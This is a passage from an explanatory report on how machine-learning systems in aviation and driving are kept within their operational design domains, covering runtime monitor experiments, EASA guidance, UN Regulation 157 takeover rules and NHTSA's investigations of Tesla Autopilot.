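| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the model's errors, about twice as many as any one alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. However, the system rejected 41% of all images, and the model's output was correct for three quarters of those.

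The result looks weaker when compared with chance. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors, equal to 8.2% of all images, while the three monitors caught errors equal to 9.7% of all images. Among the images that passed all three monitors, the model was still wrong about 18% of the time, down from 20%. Individually, the ODD and OOD monitors were hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the OMS monitor was clearly better, as the model was almost twice as likely to be wrong on an image that monitor rejected as on the average image.

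That is a harsh standard for an ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits. When it rejected an image the model had read correctly, the aircraft was outside the cone, so the warning was correct even though the model made no error. Whether an alarm counts as false depends on what it is supposed to indicate. A company that doesn't decide this in advance can describe the same log as full of false alarms or free of them.

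The team also made 15 damaged versions of each test image by applying extra brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor did well at catching the resulting errors, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With the mildest noise, the model still read 68% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected practically all the images. In the thickest fog, the model was right 71% of the time and the monitor rejected 95% of the images. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such conditions are rare and the written ODD already forbids approaches in fog.

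The OOD monitor missed other kinds of image damage. A medium level of frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, nearly doubled the model's error rate to 39%, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The OMS monitor was the best of the three on ordinary images, but under the heaviest noise, when the model was wrong on 82% of images, it caught only about 6% of the errors. These results support the team's decision to put the ODD and OOD checks before the model and the OMS check after it.

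Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good predictions to be used in safety-critical systems. They deliberately chose simple methods, so more advanced ones might do considerably better. They also treated each image separately, whereas a landing produces a sequence of images that a monitor could compare.

### When one alarm in eleven is correct

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 approach in 1,000 is out of bounds, and that a monitor catches 95% of these while giving a false alarm on 1% of the others. In 100,000 approaches, 100 are out of bounds and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

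95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

The figure is low because the event has a low base rate, meaning that it is rare. A low base rate doesn't explain the poor results in the runway experiment, where the model erred on one image in five and a good monitor would easily have done well. If the model improved until it erred on only one image in 1,000, and the three monitors still caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct predictions, only about one rejection in 800 would be justified.

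For the pilot, the alarm raises the chance that the approach is out of bounds from 0.1% to 8.7%. Breaking off the landing is the right response if continuing an out-of-bounds approach is more than about 10.5 times as bad as abandoning one that is within bounds, which may well be the case. But a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would get about two alarms in that time, and a correct one only about once every five years. After several false alarms, the pilot may well start to discount them, as clinicians do with hospital alerts. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about one in 20,000 approaches without an alarm would be out of bounds.

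These figures count one decision per approach. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each image, an approach with 100 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Designers can require the alarm to persist over several images, but that delays the warning when the aircraft is near the ground. They can also require two monitors to raise an alarm together. If a second monitor were equally good and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 90% of joint alarms would be correct, and the pair would still catch 90% of the out-of-bounds approaches. In practice, the same patch of haze may cause errors in both. The runway system instead rejected an image if any one monitor raised an alarm, which catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

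After 100,000 approaches, the alarm log contains 1,094 entries, of which 95 are correct. The five out-of-bounds approaches that the monitor missed are not in the log. To find them, a reviewer would need recordings of approaches without alarms and would have to check a very large number of them.

Counting alarms is also a poor way to notice that conditions have become worse. If the share of out-of-bounds approaches doubled, the number of alarms in 100,000 approaches would rise from 1,094 to about 1,188, or less than 9%. A small airline with 5,000 approaches would see about 59 alarms instead of the expected 55, which is well within ordinary variation. An airline that used the alarm count as a safety performance indicator could easily miss the doubling. A better indicator would count only the alarms that someone had confirmed, but the airline would have to pay people to examine roughly eleven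 alarms for every correct one.

### Deriving an ODD from data

All of this assumes that somebody can state the bounds. Engineers can usually do so for software that works from position and speed. But as Dario and colleagues point out, companies tend to use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification, and have the model learn from examples instead. Nobody can list the combinations of pixel values that make up an acceptable picture of a runway. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the ODD in terms of the data instead of the driving scenarios that car makers use.

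Even when the conditions have names, the relations between them can be hard to specify. Experts may know the range of landing speeds and the range of visibilities, but the acceptable speed depends on the visibility and the weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes many such relations as almost impossible to write down in advance. A list of separate ranges allows every combination of permitted values, including some that no one has ever flown. The tightest convex shape around the recorded flights has a similar weakness, because it may enclose gaps where no flights were recorded.

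Christensen and colleagues therefore build the ODD from records of actual conditions. Each record becomes an anchor point xᵢ, and any new condition x gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to that anchor:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The expression in the exponent is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, now measured from a single record instead of from the average of all of them. The matrix Σᵢ sets how far the influence of each record extends. The method then combines the scores of all N anchors:

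α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The new condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. A condition that scores 0.4 against one recorded flight and close to zero against the others is outside the ODD. If it scores 0.4 against two flights, the combined score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so it is inside. Engineers set the real threshold by conformal calibration, after documenting how many acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

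They can also supply examples of conditions that must stay outside. If one of these scores too high, the method shrinks the influence of the anchor that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until every forbidden example is safely below the threshold. Christensen and colleagues proved that this process always ends. The same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of their order, which should help a certification authority repeat the calculation. The researchers avoided neural networks for this purpose because a learned detector would need its own training, safety argument and ODD.

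An ODD built this way is close to a tested envelope, since it covers conditions that somebody has records of. This would prevent cases like the delivery robot in the cloudburst. However, a record shows only that a condition occurred, not whether the system performed well in it, and someone still has to decide which records are acceptable.

Christensen and colleagues also see an advantage in being able to update the ODD as new data arrive. Such updates could lead to the same normalization of deviance as in the shuttle programme. The method offers some protection because it merges near-identical records, so a hundred flights in the same weather enlarge the ODD no more than one does. But a single flight in new weather enlarges it unless somebody classes that flight as unacceptable. An institution that updates its ODD automatically would therefore extend the approved conditions without anyone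 approving the additions.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them. The model must be frozen when it is approved, so systems that keep learning in flight are outside the paper's scope.

EASA uses two terms where most others use one. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions for the whole system, and the ODD describes them for the learned component, in enough detail for engineers to choose training data. The OD of a runway detector might specify clear daylight, while its ODD might add ranges of brightness and contrast. The ODD may be wider than the OD on some conditions, because training a model on data slightly beyond its operating limits can improve its performance near them. An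 aircraft could therefore be outside the OD while the component is still inside its ODD, so a monitor for one could not replace a monitor for the other.

The applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, must define the ODD's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. Experts on the component and on the surrounding system should then review the definition for correctness and completeness. EASA also wants evidence that the tests cover the whole ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the space of conditions into small cells and check each one for data and stable performance, but this becomes very hard as the number of conditions grows. Splitting each of the landing cone's six values into ten intervals gives a million cells, and the 6,410 training images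 could occupy at most 0.6% of them. Splitting the four image properties in the same way would bring the total to ten billion.

The monitoring objectives in the concept paper largely match the three monitors. The system should check that its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution, which covers the work of the ODD and OOD monitors. It should also check that its outputs stay within the expected performance and confidence level, which is roughly the work of an OMS monitor. When inputs leave the ODD, EASA expects the component to have some way to keep behaving as intended. Outside the OD, the intended function is no longer possible, so alerts and procedures have to keep the operation safe. The paper acknowledges that these limits are much harder to monitor for images than for a few simple sensor readings.

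For now, EASA also will not accept learned components at the two highest levels of software and hardware assurance, which aviation reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A runway detector that advises a pilot who can see the runway is therefore much more likely to be approved than one the landing depends on.

### From an alarm to an airworthiness directive

EASA wants companies to record the results of all this monitoring for three groups. The airline uses the record to check that its operations are safe. The applicant uses it to check that the assumptions behind the approval still hold, for instance that the inputs have not drifted away from the ODD. Official investigators use it to reconstruct an accident, so an airborne system also needs a copy in a memory unit that can survive a crash.

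Recording should begin by the time the AI system starts operating and continue for as long as it runs. This would also capture data from flights without alarms, which would help with the approaches that a monitor misses. The record should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and the system's inputs and outputs during the deviation. The people who monitor safety should have timely and complete access to the data and tools to make it readable. EASA also asks applicants to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in preparation for service, which would make it harder to choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

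An alarm in the cockpit can reach the airline's safety staff through its flight data monitoring programme, in which they analyse recordings from routine flights. Airlines must run such a programme for some large aeroplanes. The problem can then be reported through a system that is older than AI. Under Part 21, the EU's rules on the certification of aircraft, the company responsible for the design must collect and analyse reports of problems, tell the authority about any potentially unsafe condition, and investigate it. If the authority determines that the condition is unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, which tells operators what they must do and by when. The directive could, for example, forbid the use of a runway detector in haze until the manufacturer has retrained it.

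This gives the warning a route to someone with the legal power to restrict the system, a route the engineers at Thiokol never had. But Part 21 covers potentially unsafe conditions, and a single alarm that is probably false hardly counts as one. Somebody at the airline or the manufacturer has to review a log of mostly false alarms and judge that some of them together indicate a danger, which is the step where NASA's anomaly logging failed.

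### Which texts are in force

Part 21 is binding law. The concept paper of March 2024 is guidance, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as neither definitive nor detailed. The paper can still affect individual projects, because EASA may refer to it in the documents that set the terms of their certification.

The rules meant to follow it were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its work to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA published one of them, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months and was the first part of a two-stage proposal, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

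The other draft is a third issue of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) published on June 3, 2026, and opened for comments until August 12. It adds more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. There might be no pilot to respond to an alarm on such a flight, so the aircraft would need to respond safely on its own.

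## UN driving rules: takeover demands and reports to the authority

Aviation authorities are still drafting rules for machine learning, but car makers have had binding rules for some self-driving cars since January 2021. Under UN Regulation 157, a car must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), ask the driver to take over, and stop if the driver does not. By 2025 the regulation applied in 59 countries and other contracting parties, according to *UN R157* (2022), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A newer UN regulation covers automated driving in general and also requires reports to the authorities, but it had not taken effect by early December 2026.

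### What Regulation 157 permits

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway once the driver has switched them on. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. Four later supplements dealt with matters such as electrical interference and lane changes, and did not change the takeover times.

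Governments and car makers each set part of the ODD. The regulation restricts the system to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and oncoming traffic is physically separated. The car maker sets most of the other limits, such as how much rain the system can handle, and must declare in its application which situations will lead to a handover.

A driver can switch the system on only if the road and the weather allow it, the system's self-check has passed, the data recorder works, and the driver is belted in and able to take over. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the regulation normally requires the system to warn the driver at once with a "transition demand", its term for a request that the driver take control.

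### A planned exit

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h towards the junction where its route leaves the motorway. The regulation classes leaving the motorway as a planned event because the system has the location in advance. The system must issue the takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before the junction even if the driver never responds.

The demand consists of a visual signal and a picture of hands on a steering wheel, together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film playing on the car's built-in screen stops. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down, but it is not normally allowed to stop. The driver can take over by holding the wheel and paying attention to the road, or by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel.

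If the driver does nothing, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop that may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers about 361 metres in that time. The regulation asks the system to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during the stop, so the braking distance is at least

v² / 2a = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

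The demand therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the junction if the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. The required distance is shorter if the car slows down during that time and longer if it brakes more gently at the end.

Ten seconds is enough to put down a phone and grip the wheel, but perhaps not to drive well. In experiments cited in SACE, drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily, and a car at 130 km/h would travel more than 1.2 kilometres in that time. The regulation sets only a minimum, so a manufacturer could give the driver longer.

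### An unplanned exit

An unplanned event is one that the system cannot locate in advance. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue a takeover demand as soon as it detects the event, but the car is not guaranteed to stop before it reaches the boundary.

The table compares the sensors' required detection range with the distance the car covers before and during an automatic stop. The detection ranges come from the regulation, and the other columns are calculated from the speed, assuming the car does not slow down before the stop begins.

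| Speed | Minimum forward detection range | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance including a stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 167 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 222 m | 284 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 278 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 361 m | 524 m |

The required ranges are long enough for emergency braking but too short for a ten-second handover. The regulation bases them on braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 130 km/h stops in about 130 metres, which leaves roughly half a second to react within the required 150 metres.

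A digital map can show a motorway exit, a toll plaza or the end of the separated carriageway from kilometres away. A traffic service may be able to do the same for roadworks or fog already reported, which lets the maker turn some unplanned exits into planned ones. But the system may detect worn lane markings that are missing from the map only when they are within sensor range. A cloudburst may give even less notice, and a load falling from the truck in front gives almost none.

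Suppose the car detects that the lane markings end 150 metres ahead. It reaches the unmarked stretch about four seconds later, roughly when the warning has to escalate. If the driver doesn't respond and the car holds its speed until the stop begins, it covers 211 metres of it before braking and another 163 metres while braking. In total, the system drives 374 metres in conditions that its maker excluded from the ODD.

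The maker therefore needs evidence that the system is safe across a tested envelope somewhat wider than its ODD, at least for the conditions a car can run into without notice. Regulation 157 doesn't use those terms, but it requires the system to keep operating during the handover and to manage every situation without unreasonable risk. This corresponds to SACE's claim that a system stays safe while it crosses the ODD boundary.

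Other rules also reduce the danger. The system must slow down when rain or fog shortens the range of its sensors. Under the regulation's table, for example, a system that can reliably detect objects only 60 metres ahead may drive no faster than 80 km/h. The system must also stop for a blocked lane without waiting for the driver. If the car or the system suffers a severe failure, the system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

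The driver's availability is also one of the conditions. A car must demand a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Sleep takes longer to detect. The system looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't confirmed at least two of them in the past 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before it demands a takeover, and waits at least ten more seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. If a maker used the longest permitted check and warning periods and the shortest permitted wait, the car would drive for 55 seconds after the last sign that its driver was awake, covering almost two kilometres at 130 km/h.

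### Stopping the car and recording the event

The minimum risk manoeuvre ends with the car stopped in the place the system can reach that reduces the risk most. This may be the hard shoulder, but if there is no shoulder or no gap in the traffic, the car may stop in its own lane with its hazard lights on. It cannot move off again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the car has been through a new start cycle. After that, the driver can switch the system on whenever the usual conditions are met, even if nobody has investigated why the car stopped.

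The car's recorder must log each time the automated driving system starts, hands over control, performs an emergency manoeuvre or begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. For a transition demand, it must also record the type of cause, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within one second, and a way to identify the software version. Investigators can read the log through the car's standard diagnostic port, and in passenger cars the log must survive a severe crash.

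A company that collected these logs from a whole fleet could count its unplanned ODD exits, much as the safety performance indicators in UL 4600 require, but it would have more trouble explaining them. The required fields don't include the weather, the location or a camera image, so the car logs both fog and faded lane markings as unplanned events. Makers may record more, but the regulation doesn't require it. If a car enters fog without detecting it, it logs nothing.

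The log stays in the car until someone retrieves it, and national law determines who may do so. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation's drafters have considered requiring room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

### The new regulation on automated driving systems

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task, including those without a steering wheel or pedals. The rules don't cover driver assistance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the driverless vehicles would have to drive at least as well as a competent human.

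Unlike Regulation 157, the new rules mostly don't rely on numerical requirements. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, said in March 2026 that the rules depend more on the maker's management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, likewise found no numerical performance requirements in the January draft, only general ones, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

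Under that draft, the maker must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for keeping the vehicle safe from development until the end of its use. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check the system periodically. The maker must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and show that its simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.

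The safety case has to describe the system's operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users it may meet. The vehicle must recognise those limits as it drives. The rules set no fixed takeover time, so the maker would presumably have to defend its own figure in the safety case. That figure could be better than a uniform ten seconds for every car, or worse if the authority accepts a weak argument. It may matter even for lane keeping, because a 2026 proposal would exempt a system from Regulation 157 if an authority had already approved it under the new rules.

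The forum adopted the rules in two versions because two treaties govern vehicle standards. One version, Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. The other falls under a 1998 agreement without that provision. More than half of the 1958 agreement's 62 members voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United States, Canada and China, which belong only to the 1998 agreement, were among the 13 countries that voted for the second version.

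Neither vote put the rules into force at once. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) sent the treaty's members formal notice of Regulation 185 on July 30 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object, and individual members can decline to apply it. Countries in the 1998 agreement must pass their own rules, and Sidley thought the United States almost certainly wouldn't adopt the UN text. On the same day as the UN notice, China published a mandatory national standard that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

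### What makers must report

Regulation 157 has some reporting provisions, but the new rules give reports a much larger role. Makers must monitor their vehicles in use, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls the events they must report "critical and significant occurrences".

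Two kinds of event directly concern the system's limits. The first is operation outside the ODD, which the draft guidance to the rules describes as a failure to meet the ODD conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists that wording as a compromise between the parties. The second is a performance problem within the declared ODD that creates an unreasonable risk or goes beyond the variation the maker expected. For example, if a delivery van's ODD allows rain but excludes snow, continuing to drive in snow would be an event of the first kind, and performing badly in rain would be one of the second.

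Makers will send the authorities short-term reports on individual events and periodic reports on fleet performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 progress note that lists templates for both, along with advice on safety performance indicators. The drafters were then still working on examples and measures for operation outside the ODD. These details determine how many warnings reach an authority. A large fleet could generate more reports than the authority could review if every brief gap in lane markings counted as an exit, but counting only long or dangerous exits would leave the maker to decide which ones were dangerous.

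The guidance cannot create new duties, but it is meant to help makers and authorities in different countries interpret the rules the same way. Governments will consider in March 2027 whether to adopt it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 may therefore be in force for a month or more before governments have agreed on what it means to be outside the ODD.

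### What the authority can do

Under Regulation 157, the authority that approved a type of car may inspect the maker's production checks at any time, and normally does so every two years. The maker must report every modification of the approved type to the authority, which then decides whether the change needs more tests or a new approval. The authority can withdraw the approval if the cars produced no longer match the approved type, and must then tell the other countries. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that finds non-conforming cars on its roads can also ban their sale and use until the maker corrects the fault.

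Those powers work best against a badly built car. A car that leaves its tested conditions may still match the maker's description, and the error may be in the description itself. An authority could still argue that the car breaches the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, but it would be arguing against its own earlier approval. A safety case makes a challenge easier. If the maker claimed that the system would detect fog in time and a report shows that it didn't, the authority can challenge that claim directly. Sidley noted that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests to back up a maker's claims.

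Authorities in different countries may also need to share warnings. If a car approved in one country enters fog in another, the second country's authority may know very little about the system. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would require the approving authority, at least 30 days before it grants approval, to send details to the other countries where the system can operate. Those countries could then comment. Another 2026 proposal would have authorities share what manufacturers have done to correct faults in their lane keeping systems.

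### The case for and against approval by safety case

Supporters of this approach can point out that a public authority examines the system before the car goes on sale. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly steps in afterwards through defect investigations and crash reports. Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the maker, as NASA's launch reviews were supposed to do. The authority can also reopen the safety case when it receives reports from the road. A flexible standard also suits a technology that changes quickly, because a fixed test can become outdated and a maker can tune its system to pass it.

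The main objection is that the authority knows the system largely from documents the maker wrote. This is partly true even of Regulation 157. The maker declares the situations that lead to a handover, the range of the sensors and the failures that justify an immediate stop, although independent testers must check the sensor range on a track. A safety case involves far more interpretation than a sensor range. HORIBA MIRA's worry about the size of safety cases and Leveson's about the bias of the people who write them also apply here.

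An authority also needs different staff for this work. An engineer with a test track can test whether a warning escalates within four seconds, but judging whether a simulation represents fog well enough requires specialists whom car companies also want to hire. Not every country will have enough of them. Under mutual recognition, a maker can get approval from one authority and sell in the other countries, so a shortage in one country affects the rest. Governments and industry began holding workshops on how to apply the rules in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supported the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

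The objection about documents is strongest before the car goes on sale, when the authority has little else to examine. Later, if the maker detects events on the road and reports them candidly, an authority willing to act could correct a mistaken approval. A fixed minimum such as the ten-second rule is cruder than a safety case but much easier to enforce. Keeping some fixed minimums alongside the safety case would make the authority less dependent on the maker's reasoning.

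The United Kingdom has taken stronger powers over vehicles already in use. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives itself. Ministers can demand information from that company, fine it, order it to correct a problem, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They could therefore narrow the approved conditions without banning the vehicle. The act makes it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold it, and senior managers can be liable. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame. The driver is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but after a takeover demand becomes responsible again once the time allowed for the handover has run out. Most of this is still untried, since the government planned to bring the full scheme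 into operation only in the second half of 2027.

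## Tesla: road limits and visibility warnings

US car makers certify their own vehicles, so the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), often learns from a crash report that a driver-assistance system was operating outside its tested conditions. NHTSA has had two long disputes of this kind with Tesla. The older one is about whether Tesla should stop drivers from using its Autopilot system on roads it wasn't meant for. The newer one is about whether Tesla's cars detect that glare, fog or dust has blinded their cameras, and warn the driver in time.

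Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles junctions, traffic lights and city streets. Both are Level 2 systems in SAE International's scheme, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver constantly watches the road. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be ready to take over immediately, without the ten seconds' notice that UN Regulation 157 requires.

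### The US defect procedure

Since June 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or Level 2 system was running at the time or in the 30 seconds before. For many of these crashes, the deadline has been one or five days after the company learns of the crash. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

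A letter from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal lists gaps in the order (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive, so NHTSA cannot calculate crash rates from the reports. They also don't have to report near misses or traffic violations. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare companies.

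When reports or complaints suggest a pattern, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the maker for records. If the office still suspects a defect, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it gathers more data and often runs its own vehicle tests. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes the case or pushes for a recall. The maker usually files the recall itself after hearing what the investigators have found. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first let the maker argue against it in public, and it may then have to defend the order in court. If the agency doubts that a recall fixed the problem, it can open a recall query to examine the remedy.

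During an investigation, the cars stay on the road and the maker can keep selling them. The agency has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk, much as Thiokol's engineers had to show, the night before the Challenger launch, that launching was unsafe. The advantage is that drivers can get a system that prevents crashes without waiting for a regulator to understand it.

### The Williston crash and the NTSB's recommendation

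On May 7, 2016, a tractor-trailer turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car drove under the trailer without braking, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. According to Teslarati, Tesla said its cameras had failed to distinguish the white side of the trailer from a brightly lit sky. That summer NHTSA asked Tesla how Autopilot determined whether its sensor input was "compromised or degraded" and how it alerted the driver, and the agency was still asking similar questions ten years later.

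NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend or seeking a recall. It wrote that Autopilot required the driver's continual and full attention, and that Tesla had added a rule that disabled the system for the rest of the trip if the driver ignored its alerts.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reached a different view of the same crash in September 2017. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot compel anyone to make them. It found that the driver had relied too much on the automation and that Autopilot's design had let him do so. Tesla intended the system for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, and the manual described this operational design domain (ODD). But the road at Williston had cross traffic, and nothing in the car prevented him from using Autopilot there. The board recommended that Tesla and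 five other makers add safeguards to confine their systems to the conditions they had designed them for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the makers had done so.

Road limits are among the easier parts of an ODD to enforce, because a car with satellite navigation and a map can generally identify the type of road it is on. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, works only on roads the company has mapped. By February 2020, five of the six makers had told the NTSB what they were doing about the recommendation, but Tesla had not formally replied.

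Tesla told NTSB investigators that limits on where a system can operate don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where conditions are acceptable. This is partly reasonable, since a driver who supervises everything the car does can also judge whether it belongs on that road. But automation tends to make people less attentive, which makes them less reliable at the supervision this arrangement depends on.

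The same kind of crash happened again on March 1, 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida. A Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a truck crossing a highway, and the car's driver died. He had switched the system on about ten seconds earlier. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits. In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Model Y struck a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA inspected the site and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

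Road limits would not have prevented every fatal crash. In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered into a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, the kind of road Tesla intended the system for. Sometimes the driver causes the crash by overriding the system. In a Texas case, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and the Model 3 crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

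### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA returned to Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. They set aside 489, for instance because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the other 467 fell into three groups:

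| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something an attentive driver could have responded to | 211 |
| The car left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. The document also reports that, across 135 incidents, 82% of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

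The crashes on slippery roads are the clearest cases of the system operating outside its operational design domain, because Tesla recommended against using it in those conditions. NHTSA's published tables don't sort the crashes by type of road, so they don't show how many the NTSB's proposed safeguard would have prevented.

The counts don't give a crash rate either. Tesla's cars mostly notify the company of a crash when an airbag or a similar device has fired, and airbags fire in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Most of the other makers NHTSA asked had even less data, since they waited for customers to file claims, so Tesla's high number of reports could partly reflect better data. NHTSA therefore looked at the circumstances of the crashes and the design of the cars rather than only comparing counts. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak checks on the driver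 with a system that could do a great deal, and that this mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, every one it had made with Autopilot up to that month. It accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", which still attributed the misuse to the driver. The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, the update made visual alerts more prominent, suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and added checks when they used Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, outside controlled-access highways. Automotive Fleet reported at the time of the recall that Tesla intended Autosteer for those highways. So the company kept the limit in its instructions but still let drivers cross it with more supervision,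 which was less than the NTSB had asked for.

### Checking the remedy

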